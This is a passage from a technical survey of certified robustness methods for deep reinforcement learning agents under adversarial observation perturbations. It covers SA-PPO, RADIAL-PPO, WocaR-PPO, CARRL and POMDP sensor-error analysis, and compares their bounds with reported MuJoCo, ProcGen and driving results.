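DDPG needs an extra step because its policies are deterministic, and the total variation distance between two deterministic policies is 1, the maximum, even if their actions differ only slightly. Zhang and colleagues imagine adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the action and penalise √(2/π) × d/σ, where d is the largest distance the action can move. For small d, this is twice the total variation distance as their main theorem defines it. The mistake is harmless in training because it only rescales the penalty.

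Ordinary gradient ascent cannot find the largest movement when it starts from the true state, because the movement is at its minimum of zero there and the gradient is zero too. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the gradient steps or compute an upper bound on the movement with linear relaxation. The noisy search can miss the worst case, so only the relaxation guarantees that training reduces it. A program can still compute U for an agent trained either way.

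### From a change in action to a loss of value

A limit on the action's movement is not yet a limit on lost reward. The missing quantity is a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the action value can change as the action changes. The derivation is short:

1. The true state is s and the agent sees ŝ, so it takes π(ŝ) instead of π(s). These two actions are at most U apart.
2. Suppose that in state s, moving the action by a distance d changes its value by at most L × d.
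3. Then Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≤ L × U.

With L = 20 and U = 0.3, the attack lowers the action value by at most 6 at this step. Unlike CARRL's certificate, this bound compares the agent's action with the one it would have taken on a correct reading, which may not be the best action.

If Q is the action value of the agent's own policy, the performance difference lemma limits the total loss over an episode to at most LU/(1 − γ), provided L and U hold in every state the attack can lead to. With γ = 0.99, the limit of 6 per step becomes 600. For comparison, ordinary PPO agents tested in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) earned an average discounted return of 422 in HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task.

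Certifying L is much harder than certifying U because L depends on the physics, while U depends only on the policy network, whose weights are known. Suppose a command of 0.50 keeps a robot upright and is worth 300, while 0.51 topples it and is worth 20. Then L must be at least 280/0.01 = 28,000. If the value jumps at an exact threshold, no finite L exists. Chen and colleagues note that robot tasks often violate the assumption that a small change in action causes only a small change in what happens next.

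A program can bound the slope of a trained critic instead, but a critic whose values are nearly right everywhere can still have the wrong slope. As with CARRL, errors of up to α in the critic's values add 2α to the limit on the loss. Standard PPO doesn't train such a critic, because it learns only the value of each state.

Bounding the critic directly doesn't require L. The bound has to allow for whichever inputs, state or action, are unknown. While a robot is operating, its action is known but its true state is not, so the bound can fix the action and cover a range of states, as in the example above. A tester in a simulator knows the state but not which action an attacker will cause, and can fix the state and bound over actions. A guarantee for later states, which nobody knows exactly in advance, has to let both vary.

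Linear relaxation allows the action to vary along with the state, because both are inputs to the critic. In the example, letting the action range from 0.9 to 1.1 while the state ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the bound from 1.5 to 1.4, and the new bound is again exact. Real critics have many more undecided ReLUs, and each added uncertain input tends to loosen the bound.

### RADIAL-PPO and the mean of a Gaussian

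RADIAL-DQN's penalty adds up the overlaps between the chosen action's range of values and every other action's range. Oikarinen and colleagues explain why this penalty does not extend to continuous actions. The sum becomes an integral, and leaving out the single chosen action does not change an integral, so the penalty would count the action's overlap with itself. The integral would also have to be estimated by sampling. Finally, the policy network has no separate output for each action, so there are no ranges to compare.

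RADIAL-PPO instead puts a worst case into PPO's loss. PPO computes the ratio of a recorded action's probability density under the current policy to its density under the policy that took it. Training raises this ratio for actions that turned out better than average and lowers it for worse ones, within limits. RADIAL-PPO computes interval bounds on the mean of the policy's Gaussian, then replaces the current density with the lowest value those bounds allow for good actions and the highest for bad ones.

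Suppose one joint has a mean of 0.2 and σ = 0.5, and the bounds allow a mean between 0.1 and 0.4. The recorded action was 0.3, and the policy has not changed since.

- If the action was good, the worst mean is the farthest one, 0.1. The density falls by a factor of e^(−0.06), so the ratio is 0.94 instead of 1.
- If the action was bad, the worst mean is 0.3, exactly at the action, and the ratio is 1.02.

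Training improves both cases by narrowing the range of the mean. The result is an upper bound on the training loss within the perturbation ball, but not on the reward an attacker can take away, because the recorded actions and the estimates of how good they were come from episodes without an attack.

### WocaR-PPO's search for the worst action

WocaR's worst-attack operator uses the lowest critic value among the actions an attacker can cause. If the actions are discrete, a program can check each one. For continuous actions, Liang and colleagues bound each output of the policy network, which gives a box that contains every action the attacker can cause. They then run 50 steps of gradient descent to look for the lowest critic value in the box.

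The box is a sound bound, but the search inside it can miss the critic's lowest value, so its result is not a certified lower bound. Suppose the critic's value peaks at 5 near the middle of the box and falls to 4 at the left end and 1 at the right end. A search that starts just left of the peak moves down to 4 and stops, missing the 1. Liang and colleagues report that 50 steps converge to a good solution in MuJoCo, which they attribute to the small size of the box, but a search can converge without finding the lowest value.

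The two approximations also bias the estimate in opposite directions. The box may contain actions that no attack can cause, especially combinations in which all joints reach their worst values at once, which makes the estimate too low. If the search misses the critic's lowest value in the box, the estimate is too high. Bounding the critic over the box would remove the second error and give a proven minimum for the critic's output, but the critic would still be a learned estimate.

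### Rewards under attack in MuJoCo

The published MuJoCo comparisons consist of rewards under particular attacks, and the choice of attack matters even more here than in Atari.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the observation that changes the policy's action distribution most, whether or not the new action is worse. The Robust Sarsa attack first learns a critic from the agent's episodes, with a penalty that keeps the critic's values stable when the action changes slightly. It then searches for the observation for which the policy's action has the lowest estimated value in the true state. The penalty uses the bound over actions described earlier. Against an ordinary PPO agent in Hopper, a one-legged robot, the attack left a reward of 2,757 when the critic was trained without the penalty and 779 with it.

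The table shows average rewards from Zhang and colleagues for SA-PPO trained with linear relaxation. ε was 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other environments.

| Robot | Agent | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,704 | 3,443 | 1,236 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,343 | 2,168 |
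| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 1,140 | 1,036 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO | 6,401 | 6,380 | 4,707 |

SA-PPO is clearly more robust than PPO, but in Hopper it keeps 93% of its reward under the MAD attack and only a third under the Robust Sarsa attack. On all three robots, the version trained with noisy gradient search, which guarantees nothing during training, did better under the strongest attack than the version trained with relaxation, which uses a looser but guaranteed worst case. In Humanoid, the gradient search version kept a reward of 6,074, compared with 4,690 for the relaxation version.

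The two versions of SA-DDPG ranked in the opposite order on the simplest task, balancing an inverted pendulum. The version trained with relaxation kept the full reward of 1,000 under the strongest of five attacks, while the other fell to 423 and ordinary DDPG to 92.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL-PPO mainly with MAD. The table gives each agent's reward without an attack and under attack at ε = 0.15, which is twice the training radius for Walker2d and Hopper and equal to it for HalfCheetah.

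| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,635 → 670 | 3,776 → 3,652 | 5,252 → 3,895 |
| Hopper | 2,741 → 970 | 3,585 → 2,248 | 3,738 → 2,499 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,566 → 1,484 | 4,175 → 4,173 | 4,724 → 4,009 |

RADIAL-PPO gets the highest reward under attack in Walker2d, but its reward also drops more than SA-PPO's, so its lead comes from walking better when it isn't attacked. Good scores under MAD are weak evidence of robustness, given what Robust Sarsa did to SA-PPO. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried an attack that plans three steps ahead with a learned model of the robot. It was about as strong as MAD, but it was designed to push the robot off its expected path, which doesn't necessarily lower the reward. They acknowledge that an attack designed to make the agent fail would be a better test.

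Liang and colleagues tested WocaR-PPO against stronger attacks, including Robust Sarsa and the learned attacker PA-AD. In Walker2d, WocaR-PPO's reward under the strongest attack was 20% higher than that of the best earlier method, which trains the agent against a learned attacker, and it needed about half as many training samples. The WocaR agent lowered its body, while the agent trained with the earlier method hopped on one leg. The lower stance is consistent with the agent having learned to avoid states in which a single mistake has serious consequences.

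A later comparison is less favourable to WocaR-PPO. Chen and colleagues trained their own agents with four random seeds and measured the loss of discounted return under random noise, MAD, PA-AD and an attack based on state values. The table gives the largest loss across the four attacks.

| Robot | ε | PPO | SA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.10 | 162.3 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| Hopper | 0.20 | 198.5 | 28.4 | 151.7 |
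| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | 253.5 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 399.2 | 11.6 | 44.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.10 | 139.0 | 23.0 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d | 0.20 | 205.3 | 128.9 | 139.0 |

SA-PPO, here trained with the noisy search, lost less than WocaR-PPO in all these cases and at the two other values of ε. This doesn't settle the ranking, because Chen and colleagues did not use Robust Sarsa, the attack that hurt SA-PPO so badly in the first table. Their discount factor of 0.99 also gives a reward 300 steps away only 5% of its weight, so a fall late in an episode barely counts.

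### What pruning does to a certified bound

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove that it can never worsen a certain bound on the return lost to an attack. The proof has three steps:

1. Zhang and colleagues' theorem limits the lost return by a constant times the total variation distance, which for a Gaussian policy is at most the movement of the mean divided by σ√(2π).
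2. The mean moves by at most a Lipschitz constant times ε. The proof bounds this constant by multiplying together a measure of the size of each layer's weights.
3. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these measures, so it cannot increase their product.

The theorem doesn't fully support the title, because a bound can fall while the policy becomes less robust. For example, suppose a policy has two hidden units that both equal its positive input s, and its output is 3s − 3s. The output is always 0, so no attack can change it. Pruning the connection that contributes −3s leaves an output of 3s, which changes by 3 for every unit change in the input, even though the product in step 2 falls from 6 to about 4.2.

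The bound is also far too loose to certify anything in the paper's own experiments. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it is about 79,000 times the product of the largest reward, the Lipschitz constant and ε. Two returns can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when it is below that limit. In Hopper, an attack of 0.075 on each of 11 readings has a Euclidean length of about 0.25, so the Lipschitz constant would have to be below about 0.01. A policy with such a small constant would hardly respond to the robot's sensors. The measure in step 2 can also greatly overestimate the constant. For a single random orthogonal layer of 256 units, it is about 13, while the true constant is 1.

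Pedley and colleagues also split the pruned policy's shortfall under attack, relative to any chosen comparison policy, into three parts: the original policy's shortfall without an attack, the reward lost through pruning, and the reward an attacker can take from the pruned policy. More pruning tends to raise the second part and lowers the bound on the third, so some intermediate amount should be best. The same large constant multiplies the bounds on both parts, so the formula can't identify that amount, and Pedley and colleagues find it by experiment.

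Those experiments support moderate pruning in some cases. In Hopper, removing the smallest 30% of the agent's weights left the normal reward unchanged and raised the average reward under attack by 26%, compared with an unpruned agent trained with SA-PPO's penalty. In Walker2d, one pruning method lowered both rewards by about 10% even at its best setting. With another method, the worst training run kept on average only 53% of the unpruned agent's reward under attack.

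### Perturbation sets that change with the state

Most of these tests allow the same ε for every sensor reading, but Chen and colleagues show that the same error can affect a robot much more in one reading than in another. In Hopper, they added a constant error of 0.4 to one normalised reading at a time. An error in the torso's angle left the reward at 3,584, about the same as the 3,548 with no error. The same error in the torso's angular velocity cut the reward to 415.

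In CARRL, the designer sets each input's ε according to how wrong that sensor can be. Chen and colleagues instead choose a tolerance β for the loss of discounted return and look for the largest set of perturbations that keeps the loss within β. The allowed perturbation can differ between readings. It can also differ between states, because a robot about to fall tolerates less error than a stable one.

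The exact problem requires the states the agent would visit under attack, which depend on the set being designed. Chen and colleagues use the states visited without an attack and add a penalty on large changes in the policy's actions. After a second-order approximation, the allowance for reading i has a simple form:

r_i = (κ − |g_i|) / M_i.

Here g_i measures how steeply a small error in that reading changes the expected advantage of the agent's action, and M_i bounds the curvature and includes the penalty. The number κ is the same for all states and readings and grows with β. With κ = 0.5 and g_i = 0.1, a reading with M_i = 2 gets an allowance of 0.2, and one with M_i = 8 gets 0.05.

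The tests covered three robots, four training methods and four tolerances. The largest loss under the four attacks stayed within the tolerance β in 37 of the 48 settings, or 77%. In some of the others it was far larger, such as a loss of 128 for SA-PPO in Walker2d at a tolerance of 40. The tolerance is therefore a useful guide to the size of the damage but not a certificate. The sets also describe what a policy can withstand, and a real attacker has no reason to stay inside them.

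For PPO in Hopper with β = 20, the loss was 2.7 with the penalty and 229 without it, which shows how much the shift in visited states matters. Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed β when the penalty stands in for the true visited states. With the penalty weight they used for that agent, the limit would be about 3.3 million even if no action were more than 1 better or worse than the policy's average.

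## New situations and other kinds of perturbation: when the certificate's assumptions fail

A per-step certificate can fail even if nobody attacks the later steps. It bounds a network's estimates of action values, so it bounds the real return only if those estimates are accurate, and they may not be in states unlike the training data. It also applies only if the true state lies inside the assumed perturbation ball, and many realistic changes to an observation fall outside a small ball.

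### Exact bounds on a wrong value

The calculation of a bound doesn't depend on whether the network was trained on similar states. Suppose the small network was trained only on states between 0 and 2, where returns are never above 4. Given an observation of 10 and ε = 0.5, the unit ReLU(s) is on throughout the ball and ReLU(1 − s) is off, so Q(a1) is 2s and lies between 19 and 21. Because neither unit switches within the ball, the linear bounds are exact, and they verify that Q(a1) exceeds Q(a2), which is 1.2. Yet the network's estimate of 20 is five times the largest return it was trained on.

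If every output is within α of the optimal action value, the correction that Everett and colleagues suggest moves the upper and lower bounds by α each, widening the certificate by 2α. In the pedestrian task, where an episode earns between −0.25 and 1, an α of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the certificate. With an α of 0.625, the correction equals the whole range of returns, so the certificate no longer rules anything out.

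The correction never changes CARRL's choice, but only because it assumes the same error for every action. If the network's error were up to 0.6 for a1, which the agent had rarely tried, and up to 0.1 for a2, the corrected linear bounds at observation 1 would be 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The agent would then switch to a2.

A single α also has to cover the worst state the agent might reach. If state 10 is possible and its true value is at most 4, α is at least 16, and every certificate grows by at least 32, even in states where the network is accurate. A separate α for each region would avoid this, but someone would have to prove that each one holds. Everett and colleagues leave open how to account for unexplored states with a guarantee.

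### Caution that leads to unfamiliar states

CARRL can itself take an agent into such states, as the attack did in the two-step example. With ε set to 2 metres, the robot in the pedestrian task ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, although its observations contained no noise. In the averaged results, reward fell significantly once ε exceeded about 0.2 metres. Everett and colleagues attribute part of this drop to very cautious actions, which take the robot to positions far from those in its training data, where the learned values may be wrong.

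Two other causes could explain the drop. The bounds loosen as ε grows, but replacing them with the tighter bounds from a linear program improved the results only slightly at large ε. Pessimism can also lower reward by itself. In Pong, where the minima were exact, reward fell when the defender's ε was larger than the attacker's.

Everett and colleagues do not report how far the robot strayed from its training data, so the size of each effect is unknown. Retraining the network on the states CARRL visits would help separate the effects. If reward recovered at the same ε, unfamiliar states would be the main cause.

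### Pedestrians who try to collide

Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL against pedestrians unlike any in training. The robot had learned among agents that stood still, walked straight to their goals or helped to avoid a collision. In the new test, all observations were correct, but the other agent decided at random once a second whether to aim for the robot's projected position or walk towards its own goal. The probability of aiming for the robot ranged up to 1.

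The robot collided more often as this probability rose. Raising CARRL's ε reduced the collisions, because a robot that allows for errors in the other agent's position keeps a greater distance. For each hostile agent, the highest reward came with an ε above zero, and larger values tended to work better against more hostile agents. The gain in reward was smaller than in the tests with false observations.

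This success came from the extra distance, which worked as an ordinary safety margin, rather than from the certificate. The true state was always inside the ball, so the bounds on the network's output were valid, but the network had learned its values among less dangerous pedestrians. A ball of 0.1 metres also doesn't cover what a hostile pedestrian can do, since someone walking at 1 metre per second moves that far in a tenth of a second.

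Even rare hostile behaviour can make α very large. If other agents change what happens next with probability η at each step, the expected return can change by up to ηγ/(1 − γ) times the range of returns, which is 99% of the range when γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01. The bound is so large because a single collision can lose the agent all the reward it would have received afterwards.

### New levels in ProcGen

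Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL in new situations using ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They trained each agent on 200 levels and then tested it on levels drawn from the full range. The agents were PPO policies, which output action probabilities instead of action values, so the results concern the training method rather than CARRL's certificate. The table gives average rewards over 1,000 episodes. The gradient attack changes pixels by up to five brightness levels, while the agents were trained for changes of up to one.

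| Game | Agent | Training levels, no attack | New levels, no attack | New levels, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | PPO | 30.20 | 26.09 | 8.51 |
| FruitBot | RADIAL-PPO | 28.03 | 26.08 | 25.81 |
| CoinRun | PPO | 8.31 | 6.65 | 3.36 |
| CoinRun | RADIAL-PPO | 7.12 | 6.66 | 6.67 |
| Jumper | PPO | 8.69 | 4.22 | 3.15 |
| Jumper | RADIAL-PPO | 6.59 | 3.85 | 3.59 |

Resistance to this attack carried over to new levels. In FruitBot, the attack lowered RADIAL-PPO's score on new levels by only 0.27 points, while it lowered the ordinary agent's by more than 17. But an agent that resists the attack can still play new levels worse. In Jumper, moving to new levels lowered RADIAL-PPO's score by 2.74 points, about ten times as much as the attack did.

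Oikarinen and colleagues observe that the gap between scores on training levels and new levels is often smaller for RADIAL-PPO. In these three games, that is because RADIAL-PPO scores lower on the training levels. On new levels without an attack, the two agents tie in FruitBot and CoinRun, and RADIAL-PPO is slightly behind in Jumper. RADIAL training therefore did not make the agents better at unfamiliar levels. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address changes in the environment. They also warn that terms like "certified defense" may reassure non-experts more than they should.

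### Changes that do not fit in a small ball

The second failure concerns the kind of perturbation. Chen and colleagues note that most work on robust reinforcement learning still models perturbations with a single type of norm ball. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the ball limits how far each pixel may change but not how pixels change together. Removing a pedestrian from a camera image changes only a small part of the image, but may change the pixels there by half the brightness range. A ball large enough to include this change is useless, because with ε at half the range an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

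A program can bound the effect of a change directly if the change has a simple formula, as a shift in lighting does but a missing pedestrian does not. In the earlier example of a lower bound with slopes of 3 and −4, independent changes of up to 0.2 in the two inputs lowered the bound by 1.4. If the inputs are pixels and a change in lighting shifts both by the same amount, again up to 0.2, the effects largely cancel and the bound falls by only 0.2 × |3 − 4| = 0.2. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest extending RADIAL to changes of this kind, such as brightness and rotation.

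Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested defended agents on realistic images whose meaning had changed, such as one showing an empty crosswalk when someone was crossing. The defences included SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN, CAR-DQN and two methods that use an image generator to reconstruct the true state.

All of the defended agents lost much of their reward in most tests. In Pong, SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN lost by nearly the largest possible margin. In a driving simulator, the best defended agent averaged 22.8, while an undefended agent that was not attacked earned 40.3. Some losses were smaller. In one test in the game Doom, where the attacker altered only a quarter of the observations, SA-DQN still scored 62, compared with 75 for an undefended agent that was not attacked.

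Sun and colleagues conclude that earlier defences looked strong partly because norm-bounded attacks barely change what an image means. On Freeway, for example, one reconstruction defence scored between 28 and 31 against norm-bounded attacks of up to 15 brightness levels, but 22 and 11 against two kinds of attack that change the image's meaning.

The altered images lie outside the ball that a certificate covers, so these results don't contradict it. Some of the loss may be unavoidable. If a false image fits everything the agent has seen so far, no calculation on that image can reveal the true state. Similarly, in the two-step example, no policy could tell the two positions apart when the attacker showed 0.5 for both.

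The attacker in these tests also had a strong advantage because it saw the true state at every step and knew the agent's policy and defences. Even so, no single attack did best on all three counts: changing an image's meaning, fitting the agent's earlier observations, and staying close to the true scene. A second sensor that occasionally shows the true scene could therefore expose some of these attacks.

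### Proving that no unsafe state can be reached

A different approach does not use action values to measure what could go wrong. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue that a bound on reward mixes safety with efficiency. In the pedestrian task, for example, a robot that reaches its goal in 60% of episodes and collides in the other 40% has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, the same as a robot that reaches its goal half the time and never collides.

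They split the agent into two networks. The first converts an image into a predicted state, such as the positions of nearby cars, and the second estimates the action values in that state. Training requires the true states, which a simulator can supply. The certificate then takes three steps:

1. Bound the first network's output over the ball around the image. This gives a set containing every state that an attack could make the network predict.
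2. Bound the action values over this set to find which actions the agent might take.
3. Try each of these actions in the simulator and repeat the process from each resulting state, up to a fixed number of steps. If the search finds no unsafe state, the agent is safe for this ε.

The program raises ε in stages, exploring only the newly possible actions at each stage. It returns the last ε for which it found no unsafe state.

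This resembles the search for the absolute worst-case reward, but errors in the two networks' outputs (predicted positions and action values) do not invalidate the result, because the program uses these outputs only to work out what the agent might do. The simulator determines whether that leads to a collision.

Splitting the calculation loses some precision, because step 1 describes the set of predicted states with a single radius γ. If an attack can shift one predicted coordinate by 0.3 and another by 1.2, step 2 has to allow 1.2 for both. Using a separate ε for each input, as CARRL does, would reduce this loss.

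In a highway simulator, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik certified agents over 5, 10 and 15 steps, counting a collision or a distance of less than 1 unit from another car as unsafe. The search rarely reached its cap of 500 nodes, which is better evidence of efficiency than the fact that it covered less than 0.01% of the possible tree at 10 steps. If each state offered five actions, a ten-step tree would have about 12 million nodes, and the cap alone would keep the share searched below 0.005%.

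Agents trained with bounds received meaningful safety certificates, but ordinary agents and those trained against a basic attack did not. The most consistent method across three driving scenarios combined RADIAL's loss with a second loss that keeps the predicted positions accurate over the whole ball.

The guarantee assumes a deterministic environment and an accurate simulator. In the main scenario, the other cars drive at constant speed, so the search doesn't cover a driver who brakes suddenly or deliberately drives at the agent. The search also ends after at most 15 steps, by which time a crash may already be unavoidable. Because the first step uses a norm ball around the image, the certificate doesn't cover an image from which a car has disappeared.

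### How wrong a sensor may be

In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) vary the probabilities of observations rather than moving an observation within a ball. They use the partially observable model, in which each state produces each possible observation with a known probability. A worn or badly calibrated sensor changes these probabilities. They look for the largest δ such that, if every probability changes by at most δ, the policy's value falls by no more than an amount the operator chooses.

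In the two-step example, suppose the sensor reports the wrong position 5% of the time. Action A is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. If the error rate rises by δ, A is worth 9 − 20δ. An operator who accepts a loss of 1, which would leave A worth as much as B, can tolerate a δ of up to 0.05, however many pixels changed to cause the misreadings.

Increasing δ never improves the worst case, so a program can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. About 24 evaluations are enough to find δ to within 10⁻⁷, the tolerance Kraske and colleagues used. Each evaluation computes the worst value over the whole episode, including misreadings at every later step.

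The problem has been solved in two versions. In one, the sensor's error probabilities are wrong in the same way throughout, as with a permanent calibration fault. In the other, the way they are wrong may depend on everything that has happened so far. The second version allows every fault the first does and more, so its limit δ is never larger. In a small rover problem with an allowed loss of 10%, δ was 0.1078 for a constant fault and 0.1006 for a history-dependent one.

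The history-dependent version is nevertheless easier to solve, because the program can choose the worst errors separately at each point in the policy's memory. The program solved a problem with 16,385 states in about 31 minutes. For the other version, it has to find one set of probabilities that is worst overall, and it ran out of memory on a much smaller problem.

The tolerable error varied greatly between tasks. In Tiger, where the agent listens to work out which of two doors hides a tiger before opening one, an allowed loss of 5% gave a δ of only 0.0031. In RockSample, where a rover decides which rocks are worth sampling, the same allowance gave a δ of 0.1413. Even with the worst possible sensor, the RockSample policy lost only 35% of its value.

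Two policies that perform equally well can also differ in how much error they tolerate. Kraske and colleagues compared a part-inspection policy designed for a machine that is 99% accurate with one designed for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Both accept roughly one faulty part in 100, but the second tolerates much larger measurement errors. Repeated measurement can provide this tolerance. If a policy accepts a part only after two independent passes, a machine that wrongly passes 9.8% of faulty parts lets through about 1%. If each machine's rate of wrongly passing faulty parts rises by 5 percentage points, the two-pass policy lets through about 2.2%, while a policy that relies on one reading from the better machine goes from 1% to 6%.

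The method assumes that an observation with zero probability in the original model stays impossible. This is a serious weakness when a sensor that the designer believes to be perfect can make errors. If the position sensor in the two-step example had an error rate of 0 instead of 5%, the analysis would allow no misreadings and would return a δ of 1, the highest possible score. A designer might similarly leave out the possibility that a pedestrian vanishes from the camera image.

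The calculation also needs a finite list of states and observations with known probabilities, which nobody can write down for raw images. The observation could instead be the output of an image-reading network, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". An operator would then have to measure how often the network is wrong, which takes many trials when δ is small. In the usual version of Tiger, for example, listening gives the right answer 85% of the time, and measuring that rate to within 0.0031 with 95% confidence would take about 51,000 trials.
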